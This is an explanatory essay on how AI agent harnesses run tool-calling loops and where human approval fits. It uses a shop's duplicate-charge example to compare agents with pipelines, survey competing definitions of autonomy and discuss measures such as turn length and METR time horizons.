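Suppose an online shop uses such a harness to answer customers. The agent has tools to find an account, list its payments and issue a refund, and the shop requires approval only for refunds. A customer writes that the shop has charged her $40 twice.

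The harness puts her message into the history as the goal (line 1) and runs the model (line 3). The model writes a provisional plan to find her account, confirm the two charges and refund one of them. It also produces a tool call to look up the account by her email address. The rules allow the call and it needs no approval, so the harness executes it (line 13) and adds the account number to the history (line 14).

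Next, the model requests the account's recent payments. The result shows two $40 entries a minute apart. One is a completed payment, and the other has the status "authorized, not captured", which means the bank has set the money aside but the shop has not collected it.

The model now runs a third time, on a text that contains her complaint, the plan and the payment list. The plan was based on two payments, but the list shows only one. The second entry is a hold, which the Nebraska Department of Banking and Finance describes as "a temporary authorization—not the final payment". A hold reduces the money available to the customer, so it is easy to mistake for a charge. American Express' *Can I dispute a Pending Charge?* notes that a merchant's duplicate charges often appear as pending and never post.

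There is therefore no second payment to refund. The payment company Stripe's guide *Review uncaptured payments* explains that staff see a "Cancel" button for such an entry instead of a "Refund" button, because cancelling releases the hold without creating a refund. The model drops the refund from its plan. It writes a reply telling the customer that she has paid once, that the other $40 is a temporary hold, and that holds usually disappear within a week. The reply also asks her to get back in touch if this one does not. The output contains no tool call, so the harness sends it to her and stops (lines 5 and 6).

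A program set up in advance to look up the account and refund $40 would have wrongly refunded the genuine payment, since that was the only one it could refund. Even this agent could have been more careful, because the shop might still collect the held money if the hold belonged to a second order. It could have checked her orders first, or cancelled the hold if it had a tool for that.

The approval check on line 10 covers only tool calls. In the example, the model wrote about a refund but never made a tool call to issue it, so nobody had to approve or reject it. The reply did reach the customer, but it went out through line 6, which skips the check. A shop that wants a person to check replies has to make sending a message a tool call too.

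### When the loop stops

The customer's case ended in the usual way, with an output that contained no tool call. Such an output shows that the model has stopped, but not that it has achieved the goal, since it may be a question for the user, for example, or a refusal. GitHub's agent software has separate signals for the end of the loop and the completion of the task. It always sends the first when the loop ends. It sends the second only if the model explicitly reports that the task is complete, and in "autopilot" mode the harness prompts the model for that report.

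Developers usually add limits that do not depend on the model's judgement. The simplest is a maximum number of steps, as in line 2. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of an agent that runs a project's tests, reads the failing code, then edits and retests it. A limit of two steps would stop this agent before it edited the code. A spending limit is less exact, because the cost of a response is known only after the response arrives. The total can therefore exceed the limit by the cost of one response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop.

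A developer can also keep the model from stopping too early. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a mode in which the user sets a condition and a maximum number of tries, such as a score of at least 90 on a test of a web page and five tries. Each time the agent tries to stop, a second model checks the condition and sends the agent back to work if it isn't met. This works best when a program can measure the condition.

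### Memory

The history is the agent's short-term memory, and it grows with every step. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in response to one message and could fill the context window. Because Codex resends the whole history at each step, the total text it sends grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The extra computation is smaller than this suggests, because each request begins with the exact text of the previous one and the computer can reuse its work on that part.

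When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces older parts of the history with a summary, which developers call compaction. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. If a user starts by telling the agent never to delete files, that instruction may be gone fifty steps later. Anthropic recommends putting lasting rules in a file that the harness adds to every request. For actions that must never happen, a rule in line 8 is even safer, because compaction cannot remove it from the program.

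Long-term memory requires more tools. Willison suggests giving the agent tools for storing and retrieving information, so that remembering something becomes another action in the loop.

### Sub-agents

A tool can be an agent. When the model calls it, the harness starts a second loop with its own history and a goal written by the first model. This arrangement led Willison to leave "set by a user" out of his definition. In Anthropic's software, a sub-agent returns only its final response, so the main agent's history stays short but lacks the details of what the sub-agent did.

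Sub-agents complicate approval. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide, a developer can require approval before a sub-agent starts, before individual tool calls inside it, or both. Approval requests from inside the sub-agent appear in the main run, where a person can deal with them. If the developer requires approval only for the start, one human decision may cover dozens of later actions.

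### Timers and events

A person's message started the loop in all the examples so far, but a clock or another program can start it too. Anthropic gives the example of a command that runs the agent every five minutes to check a proposed code change, respond to reviewers' comments and fix failed tests. Here, a timer runs the whole pseudocode program from line 1 with the same goal each time.

Anthropic also offers scheduled tasks, which it previously called "routines". They run on Anthropic's computers, so they continue when the user's laptop is closed. They can start on a schedule, in response to an event such as a new code change, or when another program sends a request. In one suggested use, a monitoring system detects too many errors in a company's software and starts the agent. The agent compares the error report with recent code changes and drafts a fix for an engineer to review.

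These runs have no approval requests, so line 10 is off throughout. The user sets limits beforehand by choosing which code, outside services and network connections the agent can reach. By default, the agent can save its work only to separate branches of the code, whose names mark them as Claude's, but it can use every outside service the user has connected. Anything it does through those services appears under the user's name.

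## Agents, pipelines and tool-using models told apart

An agent that starts on a timer and never asks for approval differs from the scheduled scripts that companies have run for decades in what determines its steps. The two can look alike from outside because both start by themselves, carry out several steps and finish with nobody watching.

A tool-using model is any model that can make tool calls, regardless of what happens after the first call. A pipeline is a system whose designer fixed the sequence of steps in code, even if models carry out some of them. An agent, as most developers now use the term, is a system in which a model chooses the steps, receives the results and decides when to stop. An agent therefore contains a tool-using model, and a pipeline may contain several.

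People often blur these terms. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that a system that calls tools and one that pursues a goal over many steps may both be called "agents", although researchers would have to evaluate them differently. Willison has written that using the word for a model that merely has tools "never felt right to me".

Four questions help to classify a system:

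- Who or what chooses the next step?
- Who or what decides when to stop?
- Can the result of one step change the steps that follow?
- Must a person approve each action?

Agents and pipelines differ in control flow. Both run on fixed code, and an agent's designer writes the loop in the harness. But within that loop, the model chooses the next tool call and decides whether to make another. In a pipeline, the designer makes both decisions in advance.

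The question about results is harder to apply, because many pipelines branch. Shin, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era*, describe pipelines and agents alike as state machines, which are always in one of a set of states S and move between them according to a transition function δ. In a static pipeline, the next state depends only on the current state and the input, where Σ is the set of possible inputs:

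δ : S × Σ → S

An adaptive pipeline also takes account of observations O made during the run:

δ : S × Σ × O → S

A failed check can send a pipeline to a repair step, but only along a branch that the designer wrote beforehand. At the other extreme, some systems can redefine their own states, transitions and goals while they run. An agent with a fixed set of tools doesn't need that ability. It only needs to be able to respond to an unexpected result with a sequence of tool calls that nobody wrote in advance.

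### The duplicate charge, built four ways

In the earlier example, a customer reports that a shop has charged her $40 twice, but the second entry is only a temporary hold. The shop could build its software in at least four ways.

The simplest version drafts a reply. An employee copies the customer's message and payment list into a form, and the software runs the model once. The model's only tool sends a message, but the software shows each call to the employee as a draft to send or discard. If the list includes the status "authorized, not captured", the model can explain the hold. If the employee copied only the message, the model cannot find out about the hold and may well apologise for a charge that never happened.

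In a fixed pipeline, a model sorts incoming messages into categories and code does the rest. For every message about a duplicate charge, the code finds the account, searches for two equal amounts on the same day, refunds one and sends a standard apology. In this customer's case, that refunds the genuine payment. A designer who knows about holds can prevent this by adding a branch that sends an explanation if either entry is uncaptured. The pipeline then handles every such hold correctly, and the model still only has to sort the message. But the pipeline will fail on the next case that nobody foresaw, such as a customer who accidentally placed the same order twice and will receive both parcels.

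In the approval version, the model runs in a loop and an employee must accept every tool call, including the one that sends the reply. The model looks up the account and the payments, then proposes a reply that explains the hold. The employee has to make three decisions even though no money moves. If the model had overlooked the hold and proposed a refund, the employee could have rejected it. If the message arrives at night, the first lookup waits until morning.

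The person who approves an action can be a customer rather than an employee. *CXBench* (2026), a set of 120 simulated customer-service tasks, includes requests to a bank to dispute a transaction. By default, the agent drafts the dispute, and the surrounding software submits it only after the customer confirms the required details.

The unattended agent is the approval version with the approval step turned off. The model makes the same two lookups and sends the same reply at any hour, without waiting for approval, so if it misses the hold, the refund still goes out.

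### Control flow and approval

The four versions fill a two-by-two table:

| | A person approves each step | No approval |
|---|---|---|
| **The designer sets the control flow** | Model drafts one reply, employee sends it | Fixed pipeline classifies the message and refunds |
| **The model sets the control flow** | Model proposes each action and waits | Model runs to completion |

Running unattended is not enough to make a system an agent. The fixed pipeline can issue refunds for months with nobody watching, but its designer chose every step. A shop can also change either property without the other. Turning approval off moves the model-driven version from left to right in the table, and requiring an employee to confirm each refund and message moves the pipeline from right to left.

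In practice, people may supervise an agent more closely than a pipeline. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that handles faults in a cloud network. An agent investigates each new kind of fault. It may read data freely, but a person must approve any change it proposes. The system records successful runs, and once enough of them have followed the same sequence of actions, it turns them into a procedure with fixed steps, in which a model only interprets or classifies information. After many more clean runs and a human review of the logic, the procedure can become ordinary code with no language model. In Malik's account, checks on that code before it runs replace the approval required while an agent is running.

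### What Anthropic and OpenAI call an agent

Anthropic's main distinction is between workflows and agents, which it groups together as "agentic systems". In a workflow, models and tools follow "predefined code paths", while in an agent, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition of an agent word for word.

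Anthropic lists five common workflow patterns:

- Prompt chaining divides a task into a series of model runs, each of which works on the previous output. One run might write an outline, a check might compare it with set criteria, and another run might write the document.
- Routing classifies an input and sends it to a specialised process, such as one for refunds or one for technical support.
- Parallelization runs independent parts of a task at the same time, or runs the same task several times and combines the answers by voting.
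- In the orchestrator-workers pattern, a central model divides the task, gives the parts to other models and combines their results.
- In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one model produces a response and another criticises it, repeatedly.

The word "predefined" fits some of these patterns better than others. An orchestrator decides the subtasks, so the designer fixes only the stages of dividing the task, working on the parts and combining the results. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later and longer guide with almost the same title, describes workflows as "predefined and static" but allows sequential ones to include routing in which a model decides the control flow. The boundary between workflows and agents therefore depends on how much the model decides, though the extremes are easy to tell apart.

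OpenAI's best-known definition, in *A practical guide to building agents*, describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". This is closer to a distinction based on whether a system needs human approval. Taken literally, it would include the pipeline that issues refunds unattended and exclude the model that waits for approval, whereas Anthropic's definition excludes the pipeline and includes the model.

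The disagreement about the pipeline disappears on further reading. OpenAI also requires a model to manage the execution of the workflow, recognise when it is complete and select tools as the situation changes. It explicitly excludes simple chatbots, sentiment classifiers and other applications in which a model does not control the workflow. (OpenAI uses "workflow" for any sequence of steps towards a user's goal, so its agents carry out workflows. In Anthropic's terms, a workflow is the alternative to an agent.)

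Whether the version that waits for approval is an agent remains in dispute. It is one under Anthropic's distinction, because the model directs the process, but not under OpenAI's one-sentence definition, because it accomplishes nothing until an employee agrees. OpenAI does not apply its definition so strictly, however. Its developer course, *Building agents*, includes a "support agent" whose suggestions a person can accept or reject. The course's definition requires instructions, guardrails and tools for acting on a user's behalf, but not independence. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents*, by contrast, describes an agent as able to "plan, decide, and act independently". In Anthropic's fuller description, agents also operate independently once the task is clear, though they may pause for human feedback.

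In *How to think about agent frameworks*, Chase (2025) calls OpenAI's one-sentence definition vague and prefers Anthropic's. Chase's company, LangChain, makes software for building both workflows and agents. He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic both basically mean a model that calls tools in a loop until it stops calling them. That is a fair reading of their technical descriptions. Under this reading, the model must control the steps, but it remains unclear whether a system that needs permission for every step acts "independently".

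### Borderline cases

A router is a pipeline if each of its routes is fixed, because the model makes one choice from a list and the designer determines everything after that. OpenAI's sample code calls a router the "Triage Agent". It passes a customer's question to one of three other components, and the one for orders has tools to track deliveries and start refunds. If the orders component can keep choosing tool calls, the system contains an agent, but not because of the router's choice. The same guide calls a component that judges once whether a customer might leave the "Churn Detection Agent", although its definition of an agent excludes sentiment classifiers. The sample code uses "Agent" to mean a model with instructions and, optionally, tools.

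Anthropic counts a generate-and-check loop as a workflow, although its repetition makes it look more like an agent, because the only possible steps are to generate and to check, in that order. In Anthropic's example of literary translation, one model translates, another points out nuances that the first has missed, and the first tries again. Results affect what happens next, and the critic's verdict may end the run. But a loop that lets a model decide when to stop is still a pipeline if the model can't choose what to do before then.

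Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model documents to draw on when it answers. The developer divides the documents into short passages and stores each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software finds the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's and puts them into the context window, and the model writes its answer. The standard version is a pipeline, in which the search always happens once, before the model answers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these systems, points out that the model cannot pause to request missing information.

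If search is instead a tool that the model can call, skip or call again with different words, the system is an agent. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) makes the same distinction based on who decides the retrieval control flow. The finished product's features are a less reliable guide. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) compares agents with improved pipelines that handle the same problems in other ways. In these pipelines, a separate classifier decides whether a question needs a search, and another component re-orders the results. The agent decides for itself whether to search and can search again if the results are poor.

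A research assistant can be a pipeline or an agent. A program that always runs five searches and summarises the results is a pipeline. In Anthropic's example of an agent, an employee asks which remote-work tools engineering teams are adopting and whether they are linked to the company's own productivity figures. The model searches the web and a company database at the same time. The web results are too general, so it searches again for engineering teams and queries the database for the periods when teams introduced each tool. It is an agent because it wrote those follow-up queries in response to what it had found. It does not need to change any files or records to count as one, since each query changes what it will read next. Chase cites OpenAI's Deep Research as a commercial example of a simple tool-calling loop, with a model trained for that task.

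Scripted office automation is a pipeline, even though it often runs without approval. A typical program repeats recorded clicks and keystrokes, for instance to copy figures from invoices into an accounting system. Malik calls such programs "brittle to environment change", because a recording captures the actions without the reasoning behind them. Adding a model that reads invoices in unfamiliar layouts makes the program less brittle, but it does not make it an agent as long as the code still determines what happens to the figures. Malik's hybrid procedures divide the work in this way, with the model interpreting the data and the code determining what to do.

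### Cost, predictability and flexibility

Malik's figures suggest how much a company can save by removing the model from recurring work. An agent's run used roughly 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and was about 50% reproducible. A hybrid run used 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and was about 90% reproducible. A run that used only code needed no tokens and was fully reproducible. Over eight months, the share of code-only runs rose from zero to about 45%, and the cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. These observations come from one organisation, without a controlled comparison, and the savings depend on the same faults recurring.

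Fixing the order of the steps does not save money if a model still carries out every one. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, tested this on business procedures such as classifying dangerous goods and detecting referral fraud. In one condition, the model received the whole procedure at the start and decided how to work through it. In the other, a server gave the model one instruction at a time, releasing the next after the model reported that it had finished. Neither condition involved human approval. In 15,475 trials with four models, the step-by-step design cost 2.1 to 2.9 times more.

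Step-by-step instructions made the models more predictable. Schabert and Peters counted a run as following the procedure if the model called at least half of the expected tools. With the instructions, the share of runs that met this standard rose from between 76% and 95%, depending on the model, to between 95% and 99%. Far fewer correct answers came from runs that didn't follow the procedure. Without the instructions, in a task that involved checks on business customers, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that bypassed the checks. The improvement depends on the measure, however. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, two of the larger models followed the procedure less often with step-by-step instructions.

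*CXBench* illustrates why skipped steps matter even if the result is right. Two agents can file the same dispute with a bank even if one of them left out something it was required to tell the customer. In the duplicate-charge case, a shop that must explain a customer's rights before closing a complaint could guarantee that step with a pipeline, but would have to check an agent's history to know whether it happened.

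The fixed order made the models less flexible, and the three larger models' overall accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points. The largest losses were in tasks with branching decisions, where a model given one instruction at a time cannot take later steps into account. The smallest model benefited more. Its rate of correct answers that also followed the procedure rose from 61.0% to 67.5%, mainly because it had difficulty reconstructing the procedure from a long document. *Beyond IVR* (2026) likewise found that customer-support agents were more reliable when the structure of the procedure guided their instructions than when the instructions stayed the same throughout.

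A compromise is to let the model choose within a fixed structure, or to use it only when the structure fails. One of Malik's coded procedures stopped working when an update changed the format of a command's output. The system went back to the hybrid version, in which a model could read the new format, and returned to code alone after several runs without errors. Chase reports that nearly all the production systems his company sees combine workflows and agents.

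In programming, where the right sequence of steps is often hard to predict, results increasingly favour agents over pipelines. *Agentless* (2024) used a fixed pipeline that located a fault, wrote a repair and tested it. At the time, it achieved the best result of any open-source system on a standard set of software faults, at low cost. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) noted that such pipelines struggle when a repair needs several rounds of changes, but found that training a model on the pipeline's separate skills made it easier to train as an agent later. *OmniCode* (2026) compared an agent and a pipeline using the same underlying model. The agent did better in most programming languages and types of task, while the pipeline remained competitive on simpler tasks. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) points out that rankings alone cannot establish whether extra accuracy is worth the extra cost.

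Per-step approval keeps the model's flexibility, since the employee can accept a step that no designer foresaw, but each step takes some of the employee's time and has to wait for a response. For the shop, the time spent on three approvals to explain one $40 hold may cost more than the model does. If the model only drafts a reply, the employee makes one decision but has to find the payments first. OpenAI recommends human oversight mainly for sensitive or irreversible actions, such as large refunds and cancelled orders, until the company using the agent has more confidence in it.

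## What sustained autonomy without per-step approval means

"Without per-step approval" means only that people don't approve every step, and they can still keep considerable control. For example, a shop that requires approval only for large refunds has given up per-step approval, but an employee still controls the action that could cost the shop the most. "Sustained" and "autonomy" are no clearer, because researchers disagree about what an autonomous system is independent of, and few specify how long it has to run.

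### Kinds of approval

Under per-step approval, an employee in the duplicate-charge case accepts the two lookups and the reply one by one.

A person can instead approve a plan before the agent starts. Suppose an employee had approved the model's original plan to refund one of the two charges. That plan no longer made sense once the payment list showed that one charge was only a hold. If the harness holds the model to the approved plan, the shop refunds the genuine payment with an employee's permission. If the model may depart from the plan, nobody has approved what it does. Plan approval therefore needs a rule for when the plan changes, such as requiring the model to ask for approval again.

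Other arrangements require approval only for exceptions, and it matters a great deal who identifies them. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) defines a "checkpoint" as a pause that the designer fixes at a particular step, however confident the model is, like the shop's approval of refunds. In "escalation", the agent decides when to stop and ask, for instance because its information is contradictory. Escalation can cover cases that no designer foresaw, but only if the model recognises them. A model that mistook the hold for a second payment would see no reason to ask.

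Agents stop on their own fairly often, but seldom to ask permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when the programming agent Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Requests for approval or confirmation accounted for 11%.

Under supervision with the power to interrupt, the agent acts unless somebody stops it. If the employee is at lunch, an agent that needs approval waits, while a supervised agent issues the refund. The power to interrupt is little use when an action takes effect immediately and the shop cannot undo it.

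Reviewing a run after it ends is too late to prevent anything the agent did. An employee who reads the history the next morning can apologise to the customer, recover the money if possible and change the agent's instructions for the next run.

Sustained autonomy means that a system chooses and runs many steps in a row without needing a human decision between them. Only per-step approval rules it out entirely. An agent with an approved plan can have it once work begins, and an agent with checkpoints can have it between checkpoints. A supervised agent also has it, even if the supervisor sometimes interrupts, because the agent can continue without the supervisor's decision.

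### Choosing steps and choosing goals

An agent that runs for hours without approval may still be carrying out an order. In the shop, the customer's complaint starts the loop, and the shop's instructions limit the answer. Both are human commands, since the model's actions depend on them. An agent that starts on a timer also follows a human command, because the person who set the timer gave a command that covers every later run.

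OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a much longer stretch of work under this kind of command. The company reports that it now has an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern chooses the steps within a task, but people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy systems.

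The boundary can be unclear, because a broad command leaves some of the goals open. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a research roadmap, contrasts two instructions to a programming agent. "Add a caching layer" names a technical goal, and the agent has to work out the changes to the code. "Ensure the reliability of the payment service" is a mandate, and the agent first has to decide which goals would serve it. Even the shop's agent sets a small goal of its own when it tries to confirm that the customer paid twice. How much a command leaves the system to decide is therefore more informative than whether there was a command.

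### Conflicting uses of "autonomy" and "agency"

Hassan and colleagues draw this distinction by defining agency as the capacity to act and carry out plans towards a given goal, and autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and formulate those goals. By these definitions, the shop's agent has agency but almost no autonomy, however long it runs unattended.

The roadmap does not keep to this standard. A few pages later, it defines agency as "executing a given plan" and autonomy as "formulating the plan itself", so autonomy now concerns the choice of steps rather than goals. The roadmap's six-level scale places Claude Code at Level 3, below the levels it labels autonomous. But under the later definition, any system that receives a goal and plans how to reach it has high autonomy, and Claude Code fits that description well.

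Safin and Balta define autonomy and agency differently. Autonomy is how much a system acts without human involvement, regardless of who made the plan. Agency is what the system can perceive and affect, so it depends on the available tools and information. At the lowest level of agency, a model works only on the text it receives. The highest level covers actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

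Applied to the shop, the three senses of autonomy give different verdicts:

| Version of the shop's software | Choosing goals (Hassan and colleagues, first definition) | Making the plan (Hassan and colleagues, later definition) | Acting without human involvement (Safin and Balta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline that issues refunds unattended | None | Low | High |
| Model proposes each action and waits for approval | Very little | High | Low |
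| Model runs to completion unattended | Very little | High | High |

Safin and Balta's sense of autonomy is the only one in which a system's autonomy changes when the shop turns approval on or off. It is therefore the best sense for discussing approval, and from here on "autonomy" means acting without human decisions. Both pipelines and agents can have autonomy in this sense. *Sustained* autonomy also requires the system to choose the steps, so the fixed pipeline does not have it. "Agency" has too many meanings to be useful here, and it is clearer to describe what a system's tools allow it to do.

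Some writers treat autonomy as an ability. Lassiter and Bent define it as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision. They point out that a capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can have a lot if it does simple calculations unattended in the background. An agent's ability to work alone therefore may not match its permission to do so, and the available statistics often measure only one of them.

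### What makes operation "sustained"

The best-known technical use of "sustained" comes from the car industry. The engineering association SAE's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), divides driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). It covers systems that perform part or all of the driving task "on a sustained basis". It leaves out automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control because they provide only "momentary intervention during potentially hazardous situations". SAE reasons that such a brief intervention does not change the driver's role.

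The standard sets no minimum duration. To count as sustained, a system must respond to external events, such as other vehicles, lane markings and traffic signs, and keep performing its part of the task between them. Adaptive cruise control qualifies because it adjusts the speed to the car in front. Conventional cruise control can hold a set speed for hours, but it does not qualify because it does not respond to external events.

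The same test is useful for software. A script that copies files all night, like conventional cruise control, does not respond to events. The shop's agent may finish within a minute, but when it gets an unexpected result, it changes what it does next and continues. A model that makes one tool call and hands control back to a person resembles the emergency brake. J3016 can't be used to decide how many steps make a run sustained, and any threshold would be arbitrary, so a developer who calls an agent autonomous would do better to report how many steps it typically takes between human decisions.

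J3016's levels also correspond roughly to kinds of approval. At Level 2 the driver supervises throughout and must correct errors, like a person who watches an agent and can interrupt it. At Level 3 the system drives but may ask a person to take over, much as an agent escalates a problem. At Level 4 the system handles its own failures, for example by pulling onto the shoulder, but it operates only under certain conditions, such as within one city centre. Level 5 removes that restriction. No level corresponds to per-step approval, because a car cannot stop halfway round a bend to wait for permission. A software agent usually can wait, because its files and databases will still be there when someone approves the next step.

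SAE assigns levels by the role the design gives the person, not by how well the person performs it. A driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, and an employee who accepts every tool call without reading it is still an approver by design, though that role doesn't show how many errors the approvals catch.

The J3016 standard avoids the word "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced systems obey their users' commands. Its definition of the driving task excludes choosing the destination. A Level 5 car may need no help for the whole trip, but a person has normally decided where it should go.

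Hassan and colleagues model their scale on SAE's driving-automation levels but sort systems by how broad an instruction they can handle. In their scheme, a Level 4 programming agent can turn a mandate into goals within a specialised field. It could still need approval for every code change, so it may not be as independent as a Level 4 car.

### Automation stage by stage

Approval need not apply equally to every part of the loop. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automated work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. The first two stages correspond to sensing, the third to planning, and the fourth to acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

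The same paper gives a ten-level scale for decisions and actions. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

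Per-step approval is level 5 applied to every action. The time-limited veto at level 6 lies between approval and supervision. The action goes ahead if the person does nothing, as it does under supervision, but the delay gives them a fair chance to object.

Separating the stages shows where a person's involvement can fail. In the simplest version of the shop's software, the employee acquires the information by hand and controls implementation by approving the model's draft. If the employee leaves out the payment list, the error occurs in acquisition, two stages before the decision, and a mistaken draft will still look reasonable to the person who approves it.

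Gathering information and acting overlap more in a language-model agent than in a cockpit, because the agent gets most of its information by making tool calls. If the harness requires approval for every call, a person must approve even a payment lookup. Information gathering stays fully automated if only refunds need approval.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues' levels start from the user's role, as SAE's do, and run from the most involvement to the least. In the duplicate-charge case, with an employee as the user, they might look like this:

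- Operator: The employee investigates the complaint and calls on the model for help, perhaps to explain what "authorized, not captured" means.
- Collaborator: They share the work. The model looks up the payments while the employee checks the customer's orders, and the employee can edit the model's draft or take over its part.
- Consultant: The model leads. It presents its plan, asks whether the shop normally cancels such holds, and revises the plan in response. The employee can comment and request changes but cannot take over directly.
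- Approver: The model makes the lookups and decides what to do. It involves the employee only if it gets stuck or wants to take a consequential action, such as a refund.
- Observer: The model does everything, including any refunds. The employee can read the log and shut the agent down but cannot advise or redirect it.

The term "approver" is misleading because Feng's approver doesn't approve every step. The approver sees only obstacles and consequential actions, and might see nothing in the duplicate-charge case, since the model never proposes a refund. Feng and colleagues mention approval of every suggested action at the operator level, but there the user also does most of the planning. An agent that plans everything and then waits for permission at each step, as in the shop's approval version, has no natural place on the scale, because the levels combine control over the plan with control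 over the actions. A developer can set these separately.

The meaning of "observer" also varies. Feng's observer has only an emergency off-switch, whereas in Safin and Balta's adaptation of these five levels, the observer "monitors and can intervene". An official who can correct a decision halfway through has much more control than one who must either let the agent finish or shut it down. A company that describes its agent as "Level 5" should say which kind of observer it means.

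Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent. By this definition, the customer is the user in the shop's case, although the employee gives the approvals. A sub-agent that asks the main agent's permission for every step therefore has low autonomy on their scale, even when no person is watching either agent. For questions about human command, only human decisions should count, so approval by an automated reviewer does not end a stretch of sustained autonomy.

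*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is how far an agent can affect its environment, which is close to what Safin and Balta call agency. Goal complexity is separate from autonomy, so an agent can pursue complicated goals with little autonomy or simple ones with a great deal. The four dimensions are useful for comparing very different systems, while Feng's roles are more helpful to a developer who has already chosen a model and its tools and must decide when to involve a person.

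### Measuring unattended running

The most direct measure of sustained autonomy is the time between human inputs. Anthropic measured this for Claude Code as the length of each turn, from when the model started working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat.

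Anthropic called turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster model, or one that uses sub-agents in parallel, finishes the same work sooner and so appears less autonomous. A long turn could also contain several human decisions, because Anthropic's list of what ends a turn does not include a pause for approval, and Claude Code by default asks the user to approve each action.

The figures also cover only interactive sessions, with a user present at least some of the time, so they would not include an agent that a timer starts at night. Models have improved considerably since early 2026, so the figures are better evidence of how people used one programming agent at that time than of how long agents run now.

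The number of steps between human decisions doesn't depend on how fast the agent works, but steps vary in size. One tool call may read a single file, while another starts a program that changes thousands. Counting interventions has a similar weakness, because a session with fewer interventions may have been shorter or easier. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which makes it less likely that they had just stopped paying attention.

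The share of actions that a person approves is easy to calculate but can be misleading. If a shop's agent makes 99 lookups for every refund and an employee approves only the refunds, the share is 1%, although a person controls all the spending. In the duplicate-charge case, the model never proposes a refund, so the share is zero whether only refunds need approval or nothing does. An auditor could not tell from that run's history which rule was in force and would have to check the harness's settings as well.

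Anthropic could usually see single tool calls, but not whole sessions, from customers who build their own agents on its models. It had Claude rate nearly a million of these calls for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10, where low scores meant following explicit instructions and high scores meant operating independently. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working averaged 8.0, while retrieving patients' medical records for users averaged 3.2. A task therefore does not have to be difficult to score high. A high score also does not prove that nobody was involved, since a customer's staff may review the results where Anthropic cannot see them.

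Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports another measure, the share of whole tasks that agents finish without human help, which at OpenAI was 46% for research tasks of two to four hours. This is closer to what an employer wants to know than the length of a turn is. But it still reflects employees' habits as well as the agent's ability, because a task counts against the agent whether it got stuck or somebody stepped in unnecessarily.

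Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", a controlled test of an agent's autonomy level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a required success rate, the tester allows approvals, then consultation, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches that rate. The least involvement it needs determines its level. This would be informative, but it is hard to reconcile with their view that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. An agent that never asks for help and often fails would receive a low level, just like a competent agent whose designers had told it to ask for help.

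### Why a 27-hour time horizon is not 27 hours alone

The most widely quoted figures about long-running agents are estimates of models' "time horizons", mostly on software tasks, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. These figures do not measure running time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours, but this does not show that an agent can work unattended for that long.

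The hours belong to people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled professionals to attempt it. They then run the agent on the tasks and fit a logistic curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. In a simple form, the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

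Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p(t) is the agent's probability of success, and β determines how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p(t) is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The formula does not include the agent's own running time.

METR says that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. If an agent with a 27-hour time horizon worked five times as fast as a person, it would finish a task that takes a person 27 hours in under five and a half hours. By definition, it would also fail at about half of such tasks, which is too often to leave it alone with anything important.

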